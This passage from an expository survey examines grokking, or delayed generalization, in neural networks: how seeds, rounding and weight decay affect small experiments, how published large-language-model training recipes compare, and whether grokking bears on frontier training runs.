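| Weight decay | Runs that succeeded | Mean best held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 42% |
| 0.01 | 27% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 82% |
| 1 | 0% | 2% |

The paper reports ten runs for each row, but ten runs cannot produce a rate of 27%. That rate matches 81 successes in 300 runs from a larger experiment at the same decay. With ten runs, a result of 20% is compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 51%, so the first two rows do not differ reliably. The rise to 90% and the collapse at a decay of 1 are much too large to be due to chance.

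The success rate also depended on coverage, which for Ootani means the share of all possible inputs in the training set. These are the results for tasks with four input digits:

| Task | 10% coverage | 20% coverage | 40% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| $ab+cd$ modulo 7 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| $ab+cd$ modulo 9 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| $ab+cd$ modulo 10 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| $(a+b)(c+d)$ modulo 10 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

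The difference between the last two rows at 20% coverage, where the product of sums looks harder, vanished when Ootani repeated both tasks with ten runs each. The results were 4 of 10 and 3 of 10. Modulo 8, the network succeeded on both tasks in all ten runs. The number of possible answers therefore mattered more than the form of the calculation, though this was not a strict rule. On a task with three digits at 30% coverage, the network failed in all ten runs modulo 5 and succeeded in all ten modulo 6.

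Coverage also explains why it can help to split a task into parts. With 160 training examples of $ab+cd$ modulo 10, a single network failed in all ten runs at a decay of 0.1. Ootani then trained one network on 80 multiplications and another on 80 additions, and the combined pair succeeded in all ten runs. A single network that also learned to write out the intermediate results still failed every time, so the extra supervision doesn't explain the pair's success. The 160 examples cover 1.6% of the full task, while 80 examples cover 80% of each part. Much of the pair's success was memorization, because in some runs the addition network was correct on the sums it had seen but failed on most others.

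### The same seed with different rounding

Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change a total. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding $5\times10^{-8}$ to 1 twice gives exactly 1, but adding the two small numbers together first and then adding 1 gives about 1.00000012. The number of processor threads sharing a calculation affects this order. A difference in the last digit at one training step slightly changes the next gradient, and over thousands of steps two otherwise identical runs can diverge.

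Ootani trained the addition network twice with each of 300 seeds, once on one thread and once on four. Each pair of runs had the same starting weights, training examples and batch order. In 49 of the 300 pairs, one run succeeded and the other failed. Held-out accuracy went from 80% to 0% for one seed and from 25% to 100% for another. The overall success rate was similar, with 74 successes on one thread and 81 on four. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes a change of more than about seven percentage points.

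A second experiment ran the same 100 seeds on an ordinary processor and a graphics processor, with a weight decay of 0.1. Of the 100 runs, 86 succeeded on one processor and 85 on the other, but 19 seeds had different outcomes on the two. Rounding changed which runs succeeded without detectably changing how many, unlike in softmax collapse, where rounding error systematically stops learning.

Ootani notes that the share of flips was similar in both experiments, at 16% and 19%, although the success rates were very different. It is more informative to compare the flips with the number expected if the two runs in each pair were unrelated. Given the success rates, that number is about 115 in the thread experiment and 25 in the processor experiment. The seed therefore had a considerable influence in the thread experiment. In the processor experiment, the 19 observed flips are close to the 25 expected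 from unrelated runs, so changing the hardware had nearly the same effect as changing the seed.

These results come from one tiny model on small tasks. The model always started from the same pretrained weights, so the seeds varied the training examples and their order but not the initialization. With 80 of 100 sums in the training set, only 20 were left for testing, so a single answer could change accuracy by five points. Raising or lowering the success threshold by ten points gave between 45 and 62 flips in the thread experiment and between 8 and 23 in the other.

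The successful runs at a decay of 0.1 also showed little delay between learning the training data and generalizing. Held-out accuracy began to rise after a few hundred passes over the data, but training accuracy was never far ahead of it. The experiments therefore measure whether the network generalized within 1,200 to 1,500 passes, and some of the failed runs might have generalized with more training. Ootani leaves open whether rounding matters as much in larger models, where its effects might average out.

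### Claims from one run or a few

The time a network takes to generalize varies between seeds even when the settings are fixed, so settings can determine the share of runs that grok within the limit without determining whether a particular run does. Kataria repeated ten configurations with five seeds each. The times typically varied by 8% around their mean, and by 18% in a configuration near the border. Suppose the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve with a spread of 18%. If the median time is 30% below the limit, about 98% of runs succeed. If it equals the limit, half do, and if it is 30% above, only 7% do. A single run would therefore almost always show whether a configuration usually succeeds when it is far from a border, but is little more reliable than a guess when it is near one.

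The uncertain zone can be much wider than that. In Manir and Rupa's two-layer network, the grokking delay differed about tenfold between seeds. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* measured how fast the weights shrank relative to the speed predicted from the settings, and even this ratio varied by 32% across 13 seeds.

Even when a few runs all have the same outcome, the true success rate remains uncertain. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) points out that ten successes in ten runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 69%. By the same calculation, three failures in three runs are compatible with a true success rate as high as 71%, and five failures in five with a rate as high as 52%. Many reports that grokking does not occur under some setting are based on three to five runs.

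Ootani gives three examples of how this misleads. Early runs suggested that one task was beyond the model's ability, that changing the number of threads suppressed grokking, and that using a graphics processor did too. Repeated, controlled runs did not reproduce any of these results. Ootani recommends reporting success rates over many seeds, recording the hardware and thread count, and comparing conditions with the same seeds.

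Small samples are less of a problem when the effect is much larger than the variation between seeds. If a tenfold change in weight decay changes the delay about tenfold in several independent studies, the result doesn't depend on a lucky seed. But even a pattern that holds across repeated runs may be specific to one kind of network. Truong found that in a multilayer network, the number of directions used by the fully trained embedding table always fell as the permitted weight norm rose, a rank correlation of −1. In a transformer, a test planned in advance gave a correlation of +0.14.

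## How large language models are trained on the same settings

Developers of large language models choose a weight decay, a learning rate, an optimizer, an initialization and a dataset, just as grokking researchers do. Most of their values are closer to those used in small grokking experiments than one might expect. The large differences are in the amount of data and how often the model trains on it.

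### Published recipes

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish few of these settings for their leading models. The fullest accounts come from organizations that release their models' weights. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and *Olmo 3* (2025) describes models from the Allen Institute for AI, a US nonprofit. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) lists settings for two more Chinese models, GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2.

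| Model | Optimizer | Weight decay | Peak learning rate | Final learning rate | Training tokens | Passes over the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Muon and AdamW | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.00002 | 33 trillion | About 1 |
| Kimi K2 | Muon variant | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.00002 | 15.5 trillion | – |
| GLM-4.5 | Muon | 0.1 | 0.00025 | 0.000025 | 22 trillion | – |
| Olmo 3 7B | AdamW | 0.1 | 0.0003 | 0.00003 | 5.93 trillion | 1 |
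| Olmo 3 32B | AdamW | 0.1 | 0.0006 | 0.00006 | 5.5 trillion | 0.93 |

Apte's list gives the number of training tokens but not the number of passes over the data, so the table shows dashes for passes. The optimizer and weight decay in the Olmo 3 rows come from *DepthBench* (2026), which uses them to train smaller models with OLMo-core, the same software used for Olmo 3.

In the DeepSeek and Olmo 3 runs, the learning rate rises to its peak during a warmup of 2,000 steps and later falls along a cosine curve. It stays at the peak for most of the run in DeepSeek but starts falling right after warmup in Olmo 3. DeepSeek-V4 uses the Muon optimizer for most of its weights and AdamW for the input and output layers and the normalization weights. The DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM models are mixtures of experts, networks that send each token through only a few of many parallel subnetworks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro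 has 1.6 trillion weights but uses 49 billion for any one token.

A model trained for a single pass can still see some texts more than once. Web text contains duplicates, and Olmo 3's later training stages reuse some of its best pretraining text. This is far less repetition than the thousands of passes in modular arithmetic experiments.

The ratio of data to weights is also reversed in large language models. Power and colleagues' transformer had about 86 weights for every training equation in its division run. Olmo 3 7B had about 850 training tokens for every weight, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 21. Grokking starts with a network that fits its whole training set by memorizing it. A network with seven billion weights cannot do this because it cannot store six trillion tokens individually, though it can still memorize particular passages.

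Initialization in large language models can be close to the settings that help produce grokking. By default, OLMo-core draws starting weights from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02. PyTorch's default standard deviation is about 0.009 for a layer with 4,096 inputs, the width of Olmo 3 7B. *Omnigrok* measures initialization relative to PyTorch's default, so OLMo-core's default for this layer is about 2.2 on that scale, not far below the value of 3 that helped produce grokking on molecules. But Olmo 3 normalizes the outputs of its layers, which removes much of the effect of larger weights.

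### How long weight decay takes to act

Decay alone takes $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps to shrink weights to 37% of their size, or 1,000 steps at typical grokking settings ($\eta=10^{-3}$, $\lambda=1$). For a large model with a learning rate of $3\times10^{-4}$ and a decay of 0.1, it takes

$$\frac{1}{3\times10^{-4}\times0.1}\approx33{,}000\text{ steps}.$$

That sounds slow, but large runs are long. Dividing the training tokens by the full batch size gives the approximate number of steps:

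| Model | Steps for decay to act, at peak learning rate | Steps in the run | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50,000 | 350,000 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37,000 | 424,000 | 11 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 33,000 | 1,414,000 | 42 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 17,000 | 656,000 | 39 |

The ratios for Olmo 3 are too high, because weight decay slows as the learning rate falls. Summing $\eta\lambda$ over the schedule gives about 21 for the smaller model and 23 for the larger one. The correction for the DeepSeek models is smaller.

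A toy network with the typical settings reaches the same total decay in roughly 7,000 to 23,000 steps. At those settings, some of the transformers in earlier experiments grokked in under 2,000 steps, and others took more than 40,000. Large runs are therefore long enough for weight decay to have the same effect as in many grokking experiments. In particular, a delay like the one in ridge regression would end well before training does, because even seven decay periods leave less than 0.1% of a starting weight that no gradient maintains.

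Large language models repeat their data far less than toy networks do. If every batch contains the whole training set, a toy network goes over the same examples 1,000 times while weight decay shrinks its weights to 37% of their original size. Each pass renews whatever the network has memorized. For Olmo 3 7B, the same decay takes 33,000 steps, and those steps cover 140 billion tokens, or 2.4% of one pass. Whatever the model stored from a single document isn't renewed in that time, so it fades unless other text supports it.

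Olmo 3 was trained without weight decay on its embeddings, the table of values that represent each token. In models trained on modular arithmetic, much of the general rule forms in the embeddings.

### Weight decay without overfitting

A model that sees each text only once has little opportunity to overfit. Apte, drawing on earlier work, says weight decay is still useful in this case because it stabilizes training and lowers the final loss.

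Apte also tested whether the weights should keep shrinking. With constant decay, the typical weight in a model of 932 million weights peaked early and had fallen by about 60% by the end of training. Apte then made decay weaker as the learning rate fell, by replacing $\eta_t\lambda$ with

$$\frac{\eta_t^2}{\eta_{\max}}\lambda,$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at step $t$ and $\eta_{\max}$ is its peak. The size of the weights then stayed roughly constant. The model also reached the constant-decay run's best held-out loss in 264,000 steps instead of 374,000. This is the opposite of what one would expect if large models generalized by moving to a smaller weight norm late in training.

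Evidence on the timing of decay supports the same conclusion. In *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining*, Arefin, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) applied decay for a tenth of the run in models with 162 million, 405 million and 1.4 billion weights. Decay at the start of training lowered the final held-out loss at all three sizes, while the same amount starting 60% of the way through raised it. In grokking, decay acts after the network has fitted its training data, so one might have expected the later decay to help more.

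One of their results resembles grokking in its timing, but it is a late change in the gap between two runs, neither of which had first fitted its training data. They trained the 1.4-billion-weight model with a weight decay of 0.15 for the first 44% of the run and none afterward. When the decay ended, held-out loss was 0.26 higher than in a run without decay. The model overtook that run only after 73% of training, and its final loss was 0.0275 lower. Arefin and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to step size. Muon's updates have a nearly fixed size, so each step changes smaller weights more in relative terms. At the end of training, long after the decay had stopped, the weights were still only 60 to 66% of the comparison run's size.

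To check this, they trained a small model with its weight norm held fixed and copied only the relative step sizes from the earlier runs. Using the step sizes from the early-decay run improved final loss by about 0.022, compared with 0.017 in the original runs. Why those step sizes help is still unexplained.

### Tuning small models and training large ones

Developers can usually afford to train their largest model only once, so they look for good settings on smaller ones. These settings do not automatically carry over to the larger model, because the best learning rate changes with the network's width and the length of the run.

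The maximal update parameterization, or μP, is a common method for adjusting the starting weights, learning rates and output multipliers of different layers as a network gets wider. For hidden layers trained with Adam, the variance of the starting weights and the learning rate are both inversely proportional to the number of inputs, so doubling the width halves both. Apte tested this with networks of width 128, 256 and 512, each trained for 5,000 steps at a range of learning rates. A base rate of 0.02 was at or near the best for all three.

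Longer runs need a lower peak. Apte uses the rule

$$\eta^*(T)=\eta^*(T_0)\left(\frac{T}{T_0}\right)^{-1/3},$$

where $\eta^*(T)$ is the best peak learning rate for a run of $T$ steps. Going from 5,000 steps to 374,000 divides the rate by about 4.2, from 0.02 to about 0.0048, which is the peak that Apte used for the largest model. The experiments behind the rule went up to only 20,000 steps.

μP is designed to keep wide networks learning features, so developers who use it avoid the lazy start that can produce long delays in generalization. Developers also judge each trial by its performance after a short run, so a setting that made a small model generalize very late would look like a failure, and they would not use it for the large model.

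The same filter can reject good settings. Arefin and colleagues chose the schedule with the lowest final loss on the 162-million-weight model, then used it on the larger model without retuning. They would have rejected that schedule if they had compared the candidates when decay ended.

The *Olmo 3* team developed its recipe on models of 7 billion weights or fewer and then applied it to the 32-billion-weight model. Small models often score no better than chance on hard benchmarks, so the team also measured the probability the models gave to the correct answer. This measure improves gradually, while accuracy can jump suddenly.

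### Loss spikes in large runs

The training loss of a large model sometimes jumps without warning, which raises the question of whether these spikes are slingshots.

*DeepSeek-V4* reports notable instability in training both models. Going back to an earlier checkpoint fixed a spike temporarily, but more followed. The team found that spikes consistently came with extreme values in the expert layers, and that the router, the part that assigns tokens to experts, seemed to make them worse. Two changes kept training stable:

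- The router used slightly older weights than the rest of the network to choose experts, which broke the feedback between them. This made training about 20% slower, so the team turned it on only for a while after a spike.
- The team capped the values inside the experts, limiting one component to between −10 and 10 and another to at most 10.

DeepSeek says it does not fully understand why these measures work. Its next model trained on 45 trillion tokens without instability, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

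Attention layers can also make training unstable. They compute scores from two weight matrices to decide how much each token draws on the others. If those matrices keep growing, the scores grow too, which can cause sudden large gradients or even make training collapse, according to *QK-Clip*. Weight decay partly prevents this, and small models rarely have the problem. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with a method that limits these scores, and *Kimi K2* (2025) reports no loss spikes in 15.5 trillion tokens. Spikes remain a problem elsewhere, since *EnergyCal* (2026) tests ways to suppress them in mixture-of-experts models trained with Muon.

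As with slingshots, these spikes happen when some values in the network grow until training becomes unstable, and weight decay can help to prevent them. Unlike these spikes, a slingshot starts in the last layer, once the network is almost certain of all its training answers. A language model never becomes that certain, because much of ordinary text is unpredictable.

In small networks, slingshots become more frequent as the constant $\epsilon$ in Adam's divisor gets smaller. DeepSeek-V4 uses $10^{-20}$ for the weights that AdamW trains, which include the output layer. If the model's spikes were slingshots, one would expect to find them in those weights, but DeepSeek traced them to the expert layers.

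There is also no sign that spikes help large models generalize. But developers would be unlikely to notice a benefit, since they usually return to a checkpoint from before the spike and discard the training that followed.

### The OLMoE study

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) make the most direct claim that large models grok during pretraining. They studied OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion weights, at ten checkpoints spaced evenly through pretraining. They report that the model groks different groups of data at different times, which they call local grokking.

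They count a training text as memorized from the first checkpoint after which its loss stays low and close to its final value. In symbols, if $\ell_i(\theta_t)$ is the loss on text $i$ at step $t$ and $T$ is the last checkpoint, the text is memorized from step $t_i^*$ if

$$\ell_i(\theta_t)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad|\ell_i(\theta_t)-\ell_i(\theta_T)|\le\delta\quad\text{for all }t\ge t_i^*.$$

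The researchers measure generalization on benchmark questions about math, code, common sense and specialist subjects. Before each test, they briefly fine-tune the checkpoint to follow instructions.

They then group the training texts by when the model memorized them, and the benchmark questions by when the model began to answer them correctly and kept doing so. A matching algorithm pairs each group of texts with the most similar group of questions. In the four math pairs they plot, accuracy on the questions rises after the loss on the texts levels off. The delay is longer for texts that the model memorized later.

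This differs from grokking in the original sense. A model can have a low loss on a text because it has learned to predict text of that kind, without having memorized the text itself. Often it cannot have memorized the text because it has not seen it yet. When training makes a single pass through the data in random order, a given text has only about a 10% chance of appearing before the first of ten evenly spaced checkpoints. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and note that earlier work might have counted such cases as generalization. Their definition can therefore classify as memorization an ability that a grokking experiment would classify as generalization.

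Training and evaluation also use different tasks. In modular arithmetic, the training and held-out examples are entries from the same table. Here, the model is trained to predict text but evaluated on exam questions, which it may well take longer to learn to answer. Comparing its performance on training text and on unseen text from the same sources would be closer to the modular arithmetic setup.

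Part of the jump in accuracy results from how the questions are sorted. Each group is defined as the questions that the model answers correctly from a certain checkpoint on, so the model must have answered them wrongly at the checkpoint before. Accuracy in that group has to jump there, even if the model improves gradually overall. The flat loss curves follow from the definition of memorization in the same way. Only the order of the two events remains as evidence, and with ten checkpoints the delays are known only to about a tenth of the run.

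Finally, OLMoE keeps receiving new data during the delay, whereas a toy network that groks trains only on examples it already fits. OLMoE trains on hundreds of billions of new tokens between checkpoints, and any of them could be why it improves at math.

Li and colleagues say that grokking in the usual sense, where a model memorizes most of its data at the same time and later improves suddenly on most tests, does not occur in this run. Their more interesting finding is that after the loss on a text had leveled off, the sequence of experts that processed it kept changing. Similar texts came to use more similar sequences, and the choice of experts became more consistent from layer to layer. Both measures correlated closely with benchmark scores, although any two quantities that change steadily over ten checkpoints will do so. Still, the result suggests that a model can keep learning after its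 loss levels off.

### A long run that never generalized

Failed attempts to produce grokking in language models are also hard to interpret. In *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White (2025) trained small character-level transformers on 196 of the 200 single-digit addition and subtraction problems, holding out the four that combine 5 and 7. A network with about 1,500 weights solved all four held-out problems in every attempt. Three larger networks, with up to 10.6 million weights, learned the training problems but failed on the held-out ones every time.

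Barron and White then trained the largest network for 1.5 million steps. It still failed to generalize, and they concluded that memorization is a stable solution rather than a phase before generalization.

The listed settings make this a weak test. The largest network had a weight decay of 0.1 and a learning rate that fell from a peak of $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-6}$. At the peak rate, decay would take about a million steps to shrink the weights substantially, and at the lowest rate about ten million. In the standard runs, the rate reached its minimum after 25,000 steps. If the long run kept that schedule, decay alone would have shrunk the weights by only about 15%, which takes about 160 steps in a typical grokking experiment. Even if the rate had stayed at its peak for all 1.5 million steps, decay would have shrunk the weights only as much as 1,500 steps of such an experiment.

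The failures of the smaller networks are more informative. Barron and White repeated their experiments with a weight decay of 0.1 for every network, using a peak learning rate of $10^{-2}$ for the two middle-sized ones. At that rate, weight decay acts within 1,000 steps, and over the 30,000-step run it had about as much total effect as 12,600 steps with typical grokking settings. The two networks still failed. They might have needed more training, as many toy networks do, but weak decay does not obviously explain their failure.

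The choice of held-out problems may also matter. The training set contains 98% of all the problems, and networks trained on that share of modular addition problems usually generalize immediately. But Barron and White held out $5+7$ and $7+5$ together, so the network never saw that sum in either order. In Tian and colleagues' experiments, holding out sums in mirrored pairs prevented grokking at a training fraction that otherwise allowed it. Four held-out problems are too few to distinguish a network that has learned nothing general from one that has learned a rule with a few exceptions.

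### Several passes over scarce text

Training conditions are closest to those of the toy experiments when developers run short of text and train on the same text repeatedly. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) varied the number of passes, the learning rate and the weight decay together. The best weight decay rose with the number of passes. For a model with 30 million weights trained for many passes, it was as high as 1.6, which is 16 times the usual value for large models and within the range used in grokking experiments.

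The size of the dataset may explain part of this. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) trained models of up to 1.5 billion weights on a pool of 1 billion tokens. With batches of 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens, one pass takes about 480 steps. At a learning rate of $3\times10^{-4}$, the standard weight decay of 0.1 would take about 70 passes to have much effect, while a decay of 1.6 would take about four.

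In this setting, the data repeat, the model may have more weights than training tokens, and strong weight decay helps, but the model does not necessarily grok. Held-out loss usually falls, levels off and then rises as the model overfits, and stronger decay may only postpone the rise. Grokking would require a second fall long afterward, which experiments of this kind are not designed to find. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* lists results for three model sizes only up to the first checkpoint after held-out loss stops improving, which is sensible if the aim is the best model for the money. It is not known whether a language model would recover if training continued for a hundred times as long.

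### Fine-tuning

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model on a smaller set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. They may train on these examples several times, and a large model can easily memorize them. Grokking therefore seems more likely during fine-tuning than during pretraining.

The other fine-tuning settings make grokking less likely. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), weight decay is 0.1 in pretraining but $10^{-7}$ in fine-tuning, where learning rates are between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$. At those values, weight decay would need at least a hundred billion steps to have much effect. Fine-tuning runs are also short. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), a model with 1 billion weights is fine-tuned on math solutions for one pass of 1,679 steps. Even a weight decay of 0.1 would need a million steps to have much effect at a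 learning rate of $10^{-5}$.

Grokking does not always need weight decay, so a fine-tuned model could still generalize late for some other reason. But the model starts with features learned in pretraining, and if those already suit the task, Kumar and colleagues' account predicts that it will generalize without a delay.

### Plateaus in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Success on a hard type of problem can stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly, which some researchers call grokking.

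Usually there is a simpler explanation. DeepSeek and many others use a method called GRPO, which generates a group of answers to each problem and compares their rewards. If every answer in the group is wrong, the rewards are all the same and the model learns nothing from that problem. Suppose each group has 16 answers:

| Chance that one answer is right | Chance that a group contains a right answer |
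|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 81% |

At first, the model almost never succeeds on its training problems, so it has almost nothing to learn from and its success rate plateaus. Each success makes further successes more likely, so the rate then rises suddenly. This is not grokking, even if the curves look similar, because in grokking the network already does well on its training problems during the plateau.

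The term "grokking" would fit if the model had long been solving nearly all its training problems while failing on new problems of the same kind, and then began to solve those too with no change in the data or the reward. To show this, researchers need to plot the success rate on both sets of problems throughout the run. They also need to rule out that the model could already sometimes solve the new problems, because reinforcement learning may only have made it do so more reliably.

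Training on very few problems would be a good place to look for grokking. Barron and White cite a study in which reinforcement learning on a single problem greatly improved a model's mathematical reasoning. A model can master one problem quickly, so any later improvement on other problems would come after it had fitted its training data. However, the model writes new solutions at every step, so it keeps training on new text, unlike a network that trains repeatedly on the same table of sums.

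## Is grokking evidence about frontier training runs?

Nobody has published a clear case of grokking, in the original sense, from the pretraining of a large language model. The effect is easy to produce in small networks, but only under some settings, and the developers of large models choose theirs with care. A frontier training run is the training of one of the most capable current models, with settings tuned in advance for performance per unit of computing power. A skeptic can argue that grokking has no bearing on such runs:

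1. Grokking occurs only in a bounded region of training settings.
2. Well-tuned frontier runs lie outside that region.
3. A phenomenon is evidence about a system only if the system lies where the phenomenon occurs.

The conclusion follows if all three premises are true. None of them is simply wrong, but each needs a qualification.

### Grokking as an edge case

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, defend much of this argument. They call grokking an edge case, a phenomenon that defies intuition "without appearing prominently in practical deep learning applications", and they say it is not a practical concern in training frontier models. They give several grounds:

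- Grokking occurs mostly on small algorithmic datasets and weakens as the dataset grows.
- Attempts to observe it in realistic settings have failed.
- On images and other ordinary data, researchers had to enlarge the starting weights greatly to produce it.
- Its striking appearance often comes from plotting accuracy, and plots of the loss are less remarkable.

The point about starting weights is well supported, for instance by Zhu and colleagues' experiments on film reviews. The failed attempts to produce late generalization are weaker evidence, because a run can easily be too short, or its weight decay too weak, for it to appear.

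Jeffares and van der Schaar still think edge cases are useful evidence, and that they are good tests of broad theories about deep learning. Research on grokking, for example, led Prieto and colleagues to a numerical fault in the softmax, and related work found that some abilities keep improving after ordinary held-out accuracy has leveled off. Jeffares and van der Schaar object to custom explanations that apply to nothing else. To parody such explanations, they "explain" grokking by counting how many of a network's weights are prime numbers after rounding, a count that does track held-out accuracy.

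Quintin Pope comes closer to the full skeptical argument in a 2023 review of grokking papers on the forum LessWrong. Pope concludes from the phase diagrams and from *Omnigrok* that grokking results from moderately bad training setups, which lead the network to memorize at first but include some weak regularization that eventually corrects the mistake. On this view, networks grok modular arithmetic but don't normally grok handwritten digits because researchers have spent years tuning setups for digits and not for modular arithmetic. The developers of a very advanced AI would presumably have a good setup, so Pope asks why anyone should expect results about grokking to transfer.

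"Avoiding grokking" can mean that a network failed to generalize during training, rather than that it generalized without delay. In one experiment, Pope reported avoiding grokking completely on modular arithmetic by training without weight decay, at a low learning rate, on the full dataset at every step, and with 64-bit loss calculations. When a reader asked what this meant, Pope explained that the network had not generalized at all in 30,000 steps.

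Pope doesn't deny that large models sometimes change suddenly. The review recommends studying those changes directly in realistic systems, so the disagreement is about where best to study them.

### What is left when the delay is gone

The experiments support the premise that grokking occurs only within a limited range of settings, but a developer does not control everything that determines that range. In the classifier that Gning and Dohmatob analyze, grokking depends on initialization, regularization, the strength of the useful signal, and the number of examples per input dimension. The last two depend on the task and the available data.

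The premise also treats grokking as a single phenomenon, though it may be two. In a typical grokking run, the network first memorizes its training examples and later becomes good at the task within a fairly short time. Settings that remove the memorization need not remove the fast improvement. When Nanda and colleagues trained on at least 60% of the addition table, training and held-out loss no longer separated, but both still fell sharply after some number of epochs.

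They found the same on a task where the network could not memorize the data because the strings of random symbols were freshly generated. Each string contained a stretch that occurred twice, and the network had to predict the second occurrence. The usual solution is an induction head, a circuit with two parts. One part records, at every position, which symbol came just before. The other finds an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and copies the symbol that followed it. Neither part helps alone on random strings, yet the network learned both in one sharp drop in loss. When trained on a small fixed set of strings, it grokked instead.

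Nanda and Lieberum (2022), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, therefore describe grokking as a sudden drop in loss (a "phase change") combined with limited data and regularization. They suggest that the drop is sudden because the parts of a circuit depend on each other. A model with only two weights shows how that could work. Let $a$ and $b$ be the strengths of the two parts, let the strength of the whole skill be $s=ab$, and let the loss be $\frac12(1-ab)^2$. The gradient for $a$ is proportional to $b$, and the gradient for $b$ is proportional to $a$, so each part improves slowly while the other is weak. If they start out equal, gradient descent with very small steps gives

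$$\frac{ds}{dt}=2s(1-s).$$

The solution is an S-shaped curve. Starting from $s=10^{-6}$, the skill takes 5.8 units of time to reach 10% of full strength, then only 2.2 more to reach 90%. Starting from $10^{-3}$, it reaches 10% in 2.4 units, but the rise to 90% still takes 2.2. The size of the starting weights affects the wait before the rise but not the speed of the rise, unless the weights are so large that there is no wait. This model has no training set to memorize, so the S shape doesn't depend on a gap between training and held-out data.

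Large language models also form induction heads, according to Nanda and Lieberum, in a fairly narrow band of training. As the heads form, the models become much better at using information from far back in a text. So at least one sudden change occurs outside the region where networks grok. Unlike grokking, this change shows up in the training loss as it happens, so a developer measuring the right thing could see it start and end.

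### Rare skills in a well-tuned run

Published training recipes support the premise that frontier runs, as a whole, fall outside the range of settings that produce grokking. A model that sees trillions of tokens about once each cannot memorize them all before it starts to generalize. But developers tune for average loss, which is a poor measure of rare skills.

Suppose a skill affects one token in a million, and learning it lowers the loss on those tokens by 3. The average loss falls by 0.000003. In experiments by Arefin and colleagues, changing the timing of weight decay lowered the final loss by 0.0275, about nine thousand times as much. A developer comparing two such schedules by average loss could not tell what either did to the rare skill. The settings with the lowest average loss might make the model learn that skill late, or not at all.

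A model can also have enough data overall but too little for a rare skill. *Grokking in the Wild* found this for most relations between real-world facts. In the discussion under their post, Nanda expects the amount of data needed for grokking to vary widely between circuits in a realistic model, so no single amount would make the whole model grok.

For a rare skill to fall inside the grokking region, the model would also have to fit the few examples of it and then keep training on them, since what it stores from a single document fades as training goes on. Facts that many documents repeat could meet this condition, but a calculation that appears once on an obscure web page probably could not.

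Muckatira and colleagues looked for a delay in how language models learn grammar by testing early checkpoints of models with 35, 60 and 130 million weights on five grammatical phenomena. Pretraining has no held-out set for a grammatical rule, so they split the test items by exposure in the training text, as a stand-in for the usual training and held-out sets. Accuracy consistently became high on the stand-in for training data before it did on the stand-in for held-out data.

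This is closer to ordinary pretraining than modular arithmetic is, and it appeared without enlarged starting weights. But the proxy is imprecise. The researchers note that the model may well have seen the relevant rule in other sentences. Items with more exposure may also be easier, in which case a model would get them right first without memorizing anything. The models are also tiny by current standards.

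Frontier runs could also move toward the settings where grokking occurs over time. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) considers grokking relevant because developers are running out of high-quality human text, and training much longer on the same text might take a model from memorizing to understanding. This is a large extrapolation from results on small algorithmic tasks. The same paper lists more efficient architectures, more computation when the model answers, and synthetic data as other ways to cope with the shortage. Synthetic data would reduce the repetition that grokking depends on.

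### Smooth averages and sharp metrics

The loss curves of large models are mostly smooth, but the models could still be learning many things suddenly. Nanda and Lieberum speculate that a large model contains many circuits, each of which may form suddenly, but that they form at different times and each affects only a small part of the loss. Thousands of small steps would then add up to a curve that looks smooth.

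Five-digit addition shows on a small scale how an average can hide sudden drops. The answer has six digits, each with its own curve. The drop for one digit, around step 270, was invisible in the average because it overlapped with the end of another drop that had begun around step 150. An average over a whole language combines far more curves, so it can hide many more drops.

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) describes a similar case in BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. When the researchers suppressed a grammatical structure that BERT normally develops, the model learned to use contexts of different lengths in a series of jumps, starting with the longest contexts, while its overall held-out loss declined smoothly.

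The largest test so far is by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*. They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 300 billion tokens and followed its loss on individual tokens of held-out text. For each token $i$ they fitted an S-shaped curve,

$$\ell_i(t)\approx\ell_i^{\text{after}}+\Delta_i\big[1-\sigma(\lambda_i(t-\tau_i))\big],$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\tau_i$ the time at which the model learns the token, $\lambda_i$ the steepness of the drop and $\Delta_i$ its size. The drops had similar shapes whether they came early or late. The rate at which the average loss falls is then approximately

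$$-\frac{dL}{dt}\approx\int p(\tau)\,g(t-\tau)\,d\tau,$$

where $g$ is the shape of a typical drop and $p(\tau)$ is the distribution of learning times. The model learned many tokens early and fewer and fewer later on, roughly following a power law. This distribution accounts for most of the shape of the smooth overall curve.

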